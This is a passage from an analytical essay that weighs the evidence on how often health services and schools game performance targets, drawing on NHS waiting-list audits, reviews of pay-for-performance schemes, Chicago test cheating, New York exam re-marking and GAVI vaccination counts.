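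The Scottish review covered only 15 acute hospital trusts, too few to show that Scottish managers were more honest or under less pressure than English ones. If each trust had the 7 per cent chance of misreporting that the English spot checks suggest, a review of 15 would still find no misreporting about one time in three. Scottish managers may have been under less pressure, since Scotland had no star ratings and, according to Bevan and Hamblin, its government continued to reward failure.

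Scotland kept a "true" waiting list, which carried a guaranteed maximum wait, and a "deferred" list without a guarantee, for patients who were unavailable for treatment. From March 1993 to March 2002 the true list fell from 84,521 people to 71,965, below the government's target of 75,000 for that date. Over the same period the deferred list rose from 13,451 to 25,270, so the combined total fell by less than 1 per cent, from 97,972 to 97,235.

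This does not prove that anyone moved patients to meet the target. The deferred list had been growing steadily since 1993, and many patients on it must really have been ill or away. The auditors did find patients at a small number of trusts who were on the deferred list but belonged on the true one. They also found that seven trusts had reclassified some procedures as outpatient work and taken the patients off the list, though as far as they could tell, the trusts had not done this to shorten it. Scotland would score zero in a count of dishonest organisations, even though the number of people waiting had hardly changed.

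### 650 patients' files

By 2014 the English target was for patients to start treatment within 18 weeks of referral. The National Audit Office's *NHS waiting times for elective care in England* (2014) examined the files of 650 orthopaedic patients at seven trusts to check when each patient's waiting-time clock should have started, paused and stopped. It found 281 files correct and 167 with at least one error. The other 202 did not contain enough evidence to tell.

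The error rate was 26 per cent if we count files and 100 per cent if we count trusts, because every trust had at least one file with an error. The number of files with errors ranged from 8 out of 99 at Dorset County to 53 out of 95 at Leeds. The rate by file drops to 6 per cent, or 37 files, if we count only errors that put a patient on the wrong side of the 18-week limit. Of these, 26 made the trust's performance look better than it was and 11 made it look worse. The auditors had not chosen the trusts or the files to be representative, so none of these percentages is an estimate for England.

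The 100 per cent figure is the least informative. Even at a trust where only 1 file in 100 contained an error, an auditor who opened 90 files would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding one. The more files auditors read, the more trusts they will find at fault, so it is unwise to compare the share of trusts found at fault in a thorough audit with the share in a quick one.

The National Audit Office could not tell whether the errors were deliberate, according to BBC News' *NHS waiting time data for elective surgery 'unreliable'*. Errors made the wait look too short in 145 files and too long in 22, which is suspicious, since careless errors might be expected to fall more evenly. But a faulty system can also make waits look consistently shorter without anyone intending it. Late clock starts were the most common error, and the services that passed patients on to hospitals did not always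 tell them when the clock had started. *Are We Truly Addressing the Elective Surgery Backlog?* describes a hospital where poor coding cut the average recorded wait for planned orthopaedic surgery by 27 days, or 11 per cent, and attributes this mainly to a software fault and human error.

Some practices shorten recorded waits within the discretion the rules allow. If patients did not respond to an attempt to arrange a first appointment, 48 per cent of trusts sent them back to their GP, which made a breach of the target less likely and put the patient at the back of the queue. Other trusts tried again and kept counting the wait. An auditor looking for false records would find nothing wrong with either policy, but the first could count as gaming under the broader definition. Including it would add almost half of England's hospital trusts to the count.

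Taking people off a waiting list raises the same difficulty. *It's the Data Wot Won It* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that staff at a London clinic for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder checked all 559 people waiting for an assessment and found 151 of them (27 per cent) unsuitable for one, some because they lived outside the borough. Removing such people makes the list more accurate, so a shorter list after a round of removals is weak evidence of gaming unless somebody has checked who was on it.

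### Evidence without a count of organisations

National figures can show that a target influenced organisations without identifying which ones responded to it. A newer version of the 18-week standard required at least 92 per cent of the patients on a trust's waiting list to have waited less than 18 weeks. Medical Xpress' *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (2023) describes a study of monthly figures from 144 trusts between January 2016 and September 2021. Up to 2019–20, unusually many trusts were at exactly 92 per cent, with a sharp drop just above it. The researchers suggest that some trusts treated only as many patients as they needed to comply, and perhaps chose whom to treat by the target instead of by clinical need. They acknowledge that they did not set out to study motives.

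The ambulance analysts could judge each trust separately because every trust had enough response times, thousands of them, to draw a curve. In this study each trust contributes only one percentage a month, and the spike appears only when the researchers pool many trusts. Some of the trusts at 92 per cent would have been there without the threshold. The study is therefore good evidence that the threshold affected the programme, but it does not establish what share of trusts were affected.

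The American scandal over veterans' hospitals presents the opposite problem, because the record gives the number of facilities investigated but not the finding for each. In 2014 a whistle-blower reported deaths among veterans waiting for care in Phoenix, where more than 1,400 people were on a secret list. *An Evaluation of Alternatives for Providing Care to Veterans* reports that by August the inspector general for Veterans Affairs was investigating 93 facilities for manipulating waiting times and had confirmed that the practice was prevalent. Neither the word "prevalent" nor the number of investigations gives a failure rate. To calculate one, we would need to know how many facilities the investigators cleared and how many they never examined.

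### From organisations to programmes

People who say that gaming always occurs and people who say that few organisations game often take themselves to be disagreeing. They may simply be using different units. Suppose that each organisation under a target misreports with probability *p*, and that what one does has no bearing on the others. The chance that a given organisation is honest is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* of them are honest is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one misreports is

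1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 7.3 per cent, the spot-check figure, a programme of ten organisations has a 53 per cent chance of containing at least one that misreports. With 300 organisations, the chance is practically 100 per cent. Even if only 1 organisation in 100 misreported, a programme of 300 would still have a 95 per cent chance of containing a case. In a national programme, then, the claim that somebody is misreporting is nearly always true, even if 99 per cent of organisations are honest.

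We learn very little about a large programme from finding one case, but more about a small one, because one case among ten organisations is already 10 per cent of them.

The calculation rests on a weak assumption, that organisations misreport independently of one another. Organisations under the same target face the same pressure from ministers and often the same loopholes, and managers move between them. If misreporting is clustered as a result, fewer programmes will contain a case than the formula predicts. Suppose that under half of all targets no organisation misreports, and under the other half 14.6 per cent do. The average is still 7.3 per cent, but only about half of the programmes with 300 organisations would contain any misreporting, whereas the formula predicts that practically all of them would. In the most extreme case, where either every organisation in a programme misreports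 or none does, only 7.3 per cent of programmes would be affected, whatever their size.

We therefore cannot convert a share of organisations into a share of programmes without knowing how much programmes differ from one another. The audits of English waiting lists cannot show this, however many trusts they cover, because all of those trusts worked within one programme. We would need evidence from many separate programmes, with an estimate for each of how much of the gain was real.

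## What systematic reviews of pay for performance in health care found

Researchers have evaluated many separate pay for performance programmes in health care. Zaresani and Scott (2021), in *Is the evidence on the effectiveness of pay for performance schemes*, analysed 116 evaluations of 62 schemes, which ranged from bonuses for British family doctors to payments for maternity care in Tanzania. Several teams have published systematic reviews of such evaluations, and others have reviewed those reviews.

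Nearly all of this work examines whether the measured results improved, which is a separate question from whether anybody gamed them. When a reviewer reports little gaming, researchers may have looked hard and found little, or they may hardly have looked.

### How many studies looked

*Systematic review: Effects, design choices, and context of pay-for-performance in health care* (Van Herck, De Smedt and colleagues, 2010) covers 128 studies published between January 1990 and July 2009. Only three of them specifically measured gaming, and they found little. In the result that Van Herck and colleagues quote, practices had wrongly left 0.87 per cent of patients out of their figures. They concluded, on limited evidence, that gaming does occur under pay for performance, and that nobody knew how much there would have been without the payments.

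Only 3 of the 128 studies can be used to estimate a rate of gaming, because the other 125 provide no evidence either way. If researchers had picked three schemes at random and found no serious gaming in any of them, the true share of schemes with serious gaming could still be as high as 63 per cent. At that rate, three clear results would turn up about one time in twenty. The three studies probably didn't cover three separate schemes either. *Effects of pay for performance in health care* (Eijkenaar, Emmert and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies of gaming from the same review, and both examined the British scheme for general practices.

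Reviewers may also have missed some studies of gaming. Van Herck and colleagues searched databases for combinations of terms for quality of care, financial incentives and the medical setting, so they could have missed a paper about doctored records that didn't use terms for quality of care. Eijkenaar and colleagues similarly warn that their overview of 22 systematic reviews may lack evidence on particular effects because no review had set out to look for them.

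Nine of those 22 reviews contain any evidence on unintended consequences, and four discuss gaming. Most of those four rely on the same early study, in which American nursing homes tended to report that patients were extremely disabled on admission and then recovered surprisingly quickly. A home that exaggerates a patient's disability on arrival can later claim an improvement that never happened. There is slightly more evidence on neglect of care that the schemes did not reward, from nine studies across six reviews. Some of the studies found that this care kept pace with rewarded care, and others found that it got worse.

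In Petersen and colleagues' 2006 review, which the overview includes, four of the 17 studies (24 per cent) reported unintended effects. This figure cannot be used directly as a base rate, because the four include both cases where providers selected easier patients and cases where they improved their paperwork more than their care, and the other 13 cannot all be counted as having looked for unintended effects and found none. It also cannot be compared with the 2 per cent from Van Herck and colleagues (3 of 128), which is the share of studies that looked for unintended effects, whether or not they found any.

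The overview summarises a 2009 review of hospital schemes by Mehrotra and colleagues, who found eight studies, all American. The best evidence came from one programme, which paid 266 hospitals for their results on 33 measures between 2003 and 2009. Scores rose by 2 to 4 percentage points more than in comparison hospitals, with no effect on deaths. The paid hospitals did about as well as the others on measures the programme left out, which is evidence against effort substitution, although nobody had checked care for other illnesses. The evidence from poorer countries was even weaker. Eldridge and Palmer, also in 2009, found 27 studies from eight developing countries, but 25 had neither a comparison group nor figures from before the payments began. Those studies cannot show whether a scheme worked or how much of a reported gain was genuine.

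The newer overviews are larger but cover gaming less. *Impact of reimbursement systems on patient care* (Wagenschieber and Blunck, 2024) includes 34 reviews of 971 primary studies. Its category of unintended consequences is mostly about selection of patients and effects on unpaid care. It also counts more documentation of patients' health as an improvement, so a scheme that only led doctors to write down more would appear in its table as a success. Earlier reviewers disagreed about whether better recording counts as success. Two teams read the same two studies of payments for immunisation, in which better records explained most of the rise, and one team classed the payments as effective and the other as ineffective.

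*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities* (Holdroyd, McCann and colleagues, 2025) found 14 relevant reviews, 12 of them on pay for performance. It notes that several of these mention gaming but gives no rate, which is reasonable because its subject was inequality. The literature has grown a great deal since 2010 without producing a much better answer to how often providers game the targets.

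### Patients left out of the count

The British scheme is the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which has paid general practices based on quality indicators since April 2004. It started with more than 150 indicators and provided 20 to 25 per cent of practices' income (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*). A typical indicator is the percentage of patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading was no higher than 150/90.

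Under a rule called exception reporting, a practice can leave certain patients out of this percentage. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* lists some of the accepted grounds: the patient already takes as much medicine as he or she can tolerate, or refuses treatment, or needs a hospital service that is not available. Without some such rule, practices would have a reason to avoid patients who are hard to treat, as *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* explains. The rule also creates an easy way to game, because the score is

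score = patients who meet the target ÷ (eligible patients − excepted patients)

A practice where 80 of 100 eligible patients meet the target scores 80 per cent. If it leaves 5 of the other 20 out of the calculation, its score rises to 84 per cent (80 ÷ 95), though no patient is healthier.

In the first year the median practice used the rule to except fewer than 6 per cent of patients. Later, a typical practice excepted about 8 per cent of its dementia patients from their yearly review (*The Influence of Primary Care Quality on Hospital Admissions*). These percentages don't measure gaming, because a high rate may come from careful doctors who don't push treatment on people it would harm, or from doctors who want the money. *Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* allows for both explanations. Telling them apart requires reading the patients' notes or finding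 other evidence that an exception was improper. Local health bodies were supposed to verify the data of practices with unusually high or low rates, but a practice that made improper exceptions and kept its overall rate near the average would not have attracted attention.

That is why the 0.87 per cent figure is useful, but it is ambiguous. If it is a share of all eligible patients, and practices excepted about 6 per cent of them, roughly one exception in seven was improper. If it is a share of excepted patients, fewer than one exception in a hundred was improper. Even under the first interpretation, the effect on scores was small. Removing 0.87 of the 100 patients in the example above raises the practice's score from 80 to 80.7 per cent.

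The first of the two British studies that Eijkenaar and colleagues describe found that exception rates were generally low, but also that they were the strongest predictor of a practice's performance, and that a small number of practices may have reached high scores by excluding large numbers of patients. The follow-up again found little sign of widespread gaming. *Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* says that concerns about gaming through exceptions "have not been substantiated". That is a fair description of the evidence, but it would also be true if nobody had investigated.

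Holdroyd and colleagues report that patients who are older, poorer or ill with several conditions are slightly more likely to be excepted, and that excepted patients are more likely to die within the following year. These findings raise some concern, but they don't prove gaming, because a standard target often makes no sense for very sick patients.

### Higher thresholds in west London

In 2008 the health authority in Hammersmith and Fulham, a London borough with 31 practices, began to pay extra for reaching thresholds above the national ones. The most revealing study of exception reporting, *Impact of ‘Stretch’ Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* (Pape, Huckvale and colleagues, 2015), compared these practices with the rest of England before and after the change.

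The scheme worked by its own measure, as the share of patients with high blood pressure who met the target rose by 3.7 percentage points more than elsewhere. Four indicators without the extra payment did not change significantly. Pape and colleagues found that exceptions for this indicator, which had fallen from about 8 per cent of patients in 2005 to 4 per cent in 2008, were 5.3 points higher after the change than the earlier trend predicted. Among the patients who were still counted, the share with controlled blood pressure was no higher than its earlier trend predicted. The average systolic pressure (the upper number) of all patients with the condition was 1.8 points higher than expected, so if anything their condition was slightly worse.

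Exceptions also rose significantly for heart disease and for blood sugar in diabetes. Among stroke patients, blood pressure control improved by 9.7 points with no significant rise in exceptions, although average systolic pressure rose too. For three of the seven indicators in the national comparison, the London practices were already following a different trend from the rest of England before the scheme began, so those comparisons are unreliable. The analysis of exceptions had no comparison group.

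For high blood pressure, this comes close to a serious failure, in the sense of a cancelled gain, because none of the reported improvement appears in patients' readings. The readings came from the practices' own records, but a practice trying to look good is unlikely to have entered higher pressures. It is less clear whether the practices gamed the target, because Pape and colleagues did not test whether the extra exceptions broke the rules. A practice that had already passed the national threshold had little reason to record that a patient was on the maximum dose until the higher threshold was introduced. Such an exception would be within the rules, but it would still count as gaming because it would raise the score without helping anyone.

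### Blood pressures, antibiotics and a choice of measures

After one Swedish region began paying for results in diabetes care, more patients there had blood pressures just below the target value. A reference region without the payments had no such increase. Fredriksson and Isaksson (2022), in *Fifteen years with patient choice and free establishment in Swedish primary healthcare*, attribute this finding to Ödesjö and colleagues, who took it as a sign that payment can lead to gaming.

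A cluster just below the target is ambiguous, as is the peak in hospital departures just before four hours. Doctors may have treated patients until their pressure was low enough, which is what the region was paying for. Or they may have measured again after a high reading and kept the lower one, or rounded down. Ho and colleagues cite British research by Wilding and colleagues that helps to separate these explanations. It found that readings were systematically lower, and at the target, when they counted towards QOF payment than at times of the year when they did not. Treatment should lower a patient's pressure all year round, so better treatment is not a convincing explanation for that difference. Ho and colleagues treat it as an example of gaming. Neither finding shows what share of practices gamed their readings, or how much of the reported gain came from gaming.

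A Swedish scheme paid primary care centres according to the share of narrow-spectrum drugs, which act on fewer kinds of bacteria, among the antibiotics they prescribed to children with respiratory infections. A centre could have raised that share by prescribing narrow-spectrum drugs to children who needed no antibiotic. The share rose, but Fredriksson and Isaksson report that Ellegård and colleagues found no sign that centres were prescribing more antibiotics overall. This is better evidence than a general statement that no gaming was found, because the researchers identified a way to cheat and checked the figure it would have changed.

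American practices could improve their results within the rules by choosing which measures they were scored on. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, now scores about 880,000 clinicians under its Merit-based Incentive Payment System, and a practice can choose any 6 of nearly 300 quality measures. In *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021) used two earlier programmes to study how practices use such a choice. Practices with 100 or more clinicians had to publish their patient survey scores but could decide whether those scores counted towards their pay.

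Roberts and colleagues ranked 301 practices by their first survey scores and divided them into fifths. In the first year, 78.9 per cent of the top fifth let the scores count, compared with 65.9 per cent of the bottom fifth, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Practices did not yet know their scores when they made this decision. Two years later, the figures were 96.3 and 67.9 per cent, a gap of 28 points. The margin of error is wide, from 9 to 48 points, because only the 140 practices that started in 2014 had been in the programme long enough to include.

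This is good evidence that practices learned to choose measures that made them look good. But two thirds of the worst scorers still let their scores count, and a practice that left its scores out may have had another reason, so we can't use the gap to calculate what share of practices gamed the measures. Making every large practice publish its scores did not help either, since patients' experiences at practices just above the size limit improved no more than at smaller, exempt practices.

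Another risk is that doctors reach the target by harming patients. If a scheme pays for low blood pressure, they may overtreat people and lower their pressure to dangerous levels. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* includes a trial at 12 hospital sites that checked for this over 20 months. Where individual doctors received the payments, the share of patients with controlled pressure or an appropriate response to high pressure rose by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 in the unpaid group. Cases of abnormally low pressure did not increase significantly. The check for harm seems to have been planned, since *Design, rationale, and baseline characteristics of a cluster randomized controlled trial*, a protocol that matches this trial's design, lists identifying "any unintended consequences" as a goal.

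### The QOF, indicator by indicator

The direct tests are few and scattered, but researchers have studied the effects of the QOF on recorded care in great detail. Ho and colleagues have combined the results separately for each indicator.

The main difficulty with such results is that British general practice was already improving before the payments began. *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies* (Naci and Soumerai, 2016) shows how badly this can mislead. In one study, the share of patients who met a cholesterol target rose from 47 per cent in April 2004, the month the QOF began, to 71 per cent two years later. The study had no earlier data, so nobody could tell whether the rise had started before the payments. Another study had monthly records for 400,000 patients with high blood pressure over seven years. The share who began treatment had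 been rising slowly since 2001 and continued to rise, with no visible effect of the QOF.

Ho and colleagues therefore compared each indicator with its own trend. They found 30 eligible studies, 11 of which had enough data, with at least three measurements before the payments and three after. The method, an interrupted time series, extends the trend line of the earlier measurements into the period of payment and measures the effect as the difference between the actual score and the line. For example, if an indicator stood at 70 per cent and had been rising by 3 points a year, the line would predict 73 per cent after one year and 79 per cent after three. If the actual scores were 79 and 80 per cent, the effect would be 6 points after one year but only 1 point after three, even though the score never fell.

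The real results closely resemble this example. One year after payment began, 74 of 83 indicators (89 per cent) were above their earlier trend, and the median difference was 6.1 points. After three years, 40 of 72 (56 per cent) were above it, and the median difference was 0.7 points. The table gives the median difference from trend, in percentage points, for each type of indicator. The last column covers indicators for which payment later ended, many of which are not in the first two columns.

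| Type of indicator | One year after payment began | Three years after payment began | Three years after payment ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks, such as measuring blood pressure | +5.8 | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex tasks, such as screening diabetic patients' eyes | +24.3 | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcomes, such as controlled blood pressure | +2.6 | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatments and immunisations | +3.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
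| All paid indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 | −12.8 |
| Indicators never paid for | 0.0 | −1.9 | Not applicable |

The payments changed what doctors did or recorded much more than they changed patients' health. Indicators that started low improved most, as one would expect, because a practice that already checks 95 per cent of its patients has little room to improve. Improper exceptions of around 0.87 per cent would account for less than a percentage point of the first-year gain.

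The three-year figure probably understates the benefit. Ho and colleagues left out 11 of the 83 indicators because their projected trend exceeded 100 per cent by the third year. An indicator at 92 per cent and rising by 3 points a year, for example, would have a predicted score of 101 after three years, and even perfect care would fall short of it. The remaining 72 have a milder form of the same problem, since a predicted score of 97 per cent is possible but not very likely to be reached. Ho and colleagues accept that this may hide some of the benefit, but point out that the pattern was similar for indicators well below 100 per cent.

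The results for the 19 indicators that the QOF never paid for, all from one study, can be read in two opposite ways. After one year the indicators were exactly on trend, and after three years they were 1.9 points below it. The drop came mainly from simple tasks, which fell 4.3 points below trend, while treatments hardly changed. If doctors were neglecting unpaid work, this is modest effort substitution. But if improvement was slowing everywhere for other reasons, the paid indicators would have slowed too, and the payments did more good than the median of 0.7 suggests. Ho and colleagues cautiously favour the first reading. Interviews with practice staff support it, since many thought they were giving less attention to unpaid care and to patients' own concerns. Some studies found evidence against it. For example, practices paid to record risk factors in one group of patients also recorded them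 more often in other patients.

Records from outside general practice are a better guide to whether patients benefited. Emergency hospital admissions for conditions that the QOF covered, and for which good primary care can often prevent admission, fell relative to other admissions, by just under 3 per cent in the first year and about 8 per cent by the third. Other programmes also aimed to reduce these admissions, so the QOF may not have caused the whole difference. Deaths from the conditions it covered did not fall faster than in comparable countries. These findings do not suggest that practices invented the gains, but they also do not show a large benefit to health.

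### When the payments stopped

Ho and colleagues also measured what happened when payments ended. The QOF dropped many indicators in March 2014, and Scotland abolished the payments altogether two years later. Across 31 indicators, scores fell a median of 10.7 points below trend after one year and 12.8 after three. This result is in one way firmer than the one for the start of the scheme, because scores had been stable before the payments ended, so the predicted trend does not assume that an earlier improvement would have continued for years.

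The size of the fall is puzzling, because if the payments had stopped making a difference by the third year, removing them should not have lowered scores by 13 points. The discrepancy is partly due to differences between the indicators. For the 14 groups of indicators with data on both events, the median gain after three years of payment was 1.4 points and the median loss three years after payment ended was 3.9. The loss is still larger than the gain, but the difference is much smaller. The old trend might also have levelled off without the QOF, and the payments may have been holding scores up all along.

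Some of the fall may have occurred only because doctors recorded less. Under the QOF's rules, a patient with no recorded blood pressure counts as having missed the target. Suppose 80 per cent of a practice's patients have controlled blood pressure and doctors record a reading for 95 in every 100. The practice scores 76 per cent. If the payments stop and doctors record a reading for only 80 in every 100, the score drops by 12 points to 64 per cent, although nobody's blood pressure has changed. The actual median fall for intermediate outcomes was 12.7 points.

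The difference between types of indicator fits this explanation. Treatment scores fell by only 2.8 points, and doctors have to write prescriptions whether or not they are paid for it. The largest falls were for complex tasks. Doctors had not routinely recorded some of these before the QOF, such as advising women with epilepsy before pregnancy, so they may have gone back to giving the advice without recording it, or they may have stopped giving it. Similarly, when a diabetic patient's foot check is missing from the record, it is impossible to determine from the practice's own data whether the doctor did the check without recording it or did not do it, which would be a real loss of care.

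The fall also does not show whether the earlier gains were real. Scores would have dropped after the payments ended if practices had been exaggerating their results, but also if they had been doing extra work for the money. Two randomised trials outside Britain, on blood pressure care in the United States and chlamydia tests in Australia, also found that improvements did not last after the payments ended.

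### Why a faded effect is not a gaming rate

After three years, 32 of the 72 QOF indicators (44 per cent) were not above trend, but this is not a failure rate on the definitions used here. The comparison with trend measures how much the recorded score changed, and gaming is one possible cause of a change. Practices can push an indicator well above its trend by altering their records. An indicator can also be below its trend when every practice has been honest, because the trend was too steep or because doctors had already done most of what they could. Under the coding rule, a target that had no effect does not count as a failure.

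The 72 targets are also not independent, because they all belong to one programme, as the audited English waiting lists did, and 46 of them concern diabetes.

Zaresani and Scott's figures come from many schemes. In the 37 newest studies, 53 per cent of 620 results were statistically significant, compared with 46 per cent in the older ones. Subtracting these shares from 100 would not give a failure rate. Zaresani and Scott counted results as significant at the 10 per cent level, so about one in ten would qualify even if no scheme had any effect, and a study that reported its findings for everyone and then for men and women separately contributed three results. The share of significant results was also about 20 percentage points lower in more rigorous studies, namely randomised trials and those that followed a comparison group over time, than in simpler before-and-after studies.

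Still, the reviews agree that pay for performance often has no lasting effect that researchers can detect. The QOF results and the death rates in American hospitals support this. So does a randomised trial of payments for lower cholesterol that Naci and Soumerai describe, in which patients improved by nearly the same amount whether or not their doctors received the payments. But all seven studies of financial incentives in *Association of Economic Policies With Hypertension Management and Control* found better treatment and control of blood pressure. A scheme's effect evidently depends on what it pays for and how well practices were already doing.

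Researchers have rarely shown serious gaming in these schemes. The London practices are the clearest case in which patients' own results did not confirm a reported gain. But researchers have rarely looked for gaming, and when they did, they usually tested for one form of it in one scheme. This literature offers very little support for the view that practices corrupt most health care targets, and only slightly more for the view that gaming is rare. Any range for the true rate depends mainly on what one assumes about the untested schemes.

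This is harder to correct because many of the figures, as with the English star ratings, come from the organisations being judged. A study that relies on those figures can miss what it needs to detect. Ho and colleagues recommend that future schemes use independent measurement where possible, instead of the data that practices report to be paid.

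## Schools, immunisation and other programmes with independent checks

In some programmes, researchers could apply an independent check to every classroom, exam paper, city or country involved. The resulting figures are more useful than a collection of scandals because they include the honest cases. The check may be a second measurement of the same thing, such as a retest or a household survey, or a search for patterns that honest reporting would be very unlikely to produce.

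### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Every May, children in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics. From 1996, the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could eventually close the school and dismiss or reassign the staff. It also held back low-scoring children in certain grades. After the test, teachers and administrators went through the answer sheets to erase stray marks and darken faint ones, which gave them an easy opportunity to change answers.

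Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for cheating by staff in the records of more than 35,000 classes between 1993 and 1999. They relied on two signs. One is a jump in scores that does not last. They ranked each class by how much its pupils gained that year and by how much the same pupils gained the year after, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest, and calculated

score fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

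A class that ranks in the middle both times gets 0.5. A class that ranks at 0.95 and whose pupils then drop to 0.10 gets about 1.7. A gifted teacher's class should not get a very high value, even after a large gain, because the pupils should keep most of what they have learned.

The other sign is an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of correct answers for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical responses. Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to choose each answer, given the pupil's other scores and background, and searched every class for its least likely block. They also measured how similar pupils' answers were across the whole test, whether they were much more similar on some questions than on others, and whether pupils got hard questions right but easy ones wrong.

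Neither sign proves cheating, since some class would have the oddest results even if nobody cheated. In ordinary classes the two signs are almost unrelated, but among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with unstable scores rises steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship in the ordinary classes to the suspicious end of the range and counted the excess over that prediction as cheating. Suppose the extended line predicts that 7 of the 100 classes with the most suspicious answers will have unstable scores, and 27 do. The estimate is then 20 cheating classes, but nobody can tell which of the 27 they are.

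By this method, 1.1 to 2.1 per cent of classes cheated on a given subject test, depending on how strict the cut-offs were. Between 3.4 and 5.6 per cent cheated on at least one of the four tests in a year. The same classes often cheated on several tests. With the loosest cut-offs, 2.1 per cent per test would add up to 8.4 per cent of classes if none cheated on more than one, but the actual figure was 4.5 per cent. Cheating also clustered within schools, so the assumption that cases are independent, already doubtful for hospital trusts, is wrong for Chicago's classrooms.

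These rates are probably too low. When Jacob and Levitt altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, their method detected the change less than 60 per cent of the time, and when they altered three answers for a quarter of the class, only 4 per cent of the time. False alarms were rare. The method found no cheating in imaginary classes of randomly chosen pupils, and it wrongly flagged a very good teacher about 2 per cent of the time. They also left out milder offences, such as giving pupils extra time or filling in blank answers. Filling in blanks seems to have been common.

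In 2002 the district let them retest more than 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating by teachers. The table gives the average gain in reading since the previous spring, in the test's own points.

| Classes | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
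| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |
| All classes in the district | 14.3 | Not retested |

The retest strongly supports the method. The classes most likely to have cheated lost more than half their gain, while the classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs. In mathematics, the suspected classes lost about a third of their gain.

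It is less clear whether the cheating was a serious failure, meaning one that cancelled most of the reported gain. In the classes most likely to have cheated, the entire reading advantage over the rest of the district was false. The effect on the district's average was small, though. If 5 per cent of classes overstated their reading gain by 16 points, the average gain would be only 0.8 points too high. That calculation covers only cheating that the method can detect, and most of a typical year's gain is ordinary learning that would have happened without sanctions.

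The sanctions did not cause all of the cheating, some of which was recorded in the three years before they began. In low-achieving classes, probation and the stricter rule on promotion each raised the rate of cheating on a test by roughly half a percentage point, compared with an overall average rate of 1.1 per cent. Average and high-achieving classes showed no increase.

### Pass marks in New York

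In New York, high school students had to pass Regents exams in five core subjects to graduate. The pass mark was 55 or 65 out of 100, depending on the year they started and the diploma they wanted. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the papers. In mathematics and science, they had to mark a paper again if it scored between 60 and 64.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010 in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. They used bunching, the technique that Gruber and colleagues applied to the four-hour target, and fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks. For example, if the curve predicts 1,000 papers between 60 and 64 but there are only 560, 440 are missing, and a similar surplus should appear at 65 or just above. The shortages and surpluses in the actual data matched,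 and Dee and colleagues averaged the two to get their estimate.

Teachers had raised 5.7 per cent of all the papers to a pass, and 43.9 per cent of those that would otherwise have just missed it. The overall rate was lower because most papers were far from a pass mark.

The second marking does not look like a simple correction of mistakes, because an impartial marker would sometimes lower a score and would have no reason to stop adding points once the paper reached 65. State markers graded the tests for younger children, and those scores show no jump at the cut-off. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking papers just below the pass mark, and the manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the marking.

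If we count schools instead of papers, the rate is close to 100 per cent, since Dee and colleagues found no significant group of schools without manipulation. A school near the bottom of the range of manipulation raised the scores on 24 per cent of the papers that would have just failed, and one near the top did so on 56 per cent.

Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers raised scores simply to help their students. In 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began to judge schools by these exams, teachers raised about 60 per cent of the near misses. From 2008 to 2010, when both did so, teachers raised 42 per cent. During a randomised experiment with staff bonuses, the rate was 41 per cent at schools that could earn the bonus and 44 per cent at those that could not. The target that mattered was the student's pass mark, so the New York figures are poor evidence of how organisations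 respond to their own targets.

A raised score increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but it reduced the chance of taking the exams for the most advanced diploma by about 10. Dee and colleagues suggest that some students went on to harder courses without a solid grasp of the introductory material, which they would have learned better by repeating the course. They could not measure whether employers came to trust the diploma less. So although the misreporting is beyond reasonable doubt, it is uncertain whether it did more harm than good.

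We also can't infer much about individual schools from a high rate among states. *K-12 Education* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, surveyed testing officials in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Over the previous two school years, 40 of the 51 had received allegations of cheating by school staff, and 33 (65 per cent) had confirmed at least one case. One allegation could concern a single teacher or many schools. In Atlanta, 82 educators at 30 schools confessed to improperly raising scores in 2008–09.

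Thirty-three states had a confirmed case of cheating, and the absence of one in the other 18 is harder to explain. If just 1 class in 1,000 cheated, independently of the others, a state with 5,000 classes would have a better than 99 per cent chance of containing a case. Some of the 18 may not have searched thoroughly. Only 21 states used formal audits to check that schools followed the rules, and only 6 forbade teachers to supervise the test in their own classrooms. The share of states with a confirmed case, 65 per cent, therefore depends as much on how well states detect cheating as on how often it happens.

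### Twenty dollars a child

From 2000, GAVI, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, gave governments $20 for each additional child they counted as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) compared official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask mothers and other carers about their children's vaccinations.

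HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged* reports that nearly 14 million additional children in the scheme's 51 countries had received the vaccine according to official figures, but 7.4 million according to the surveys. GAVI had paid $290 million, but should have paid about $150 million based on the survey figures.

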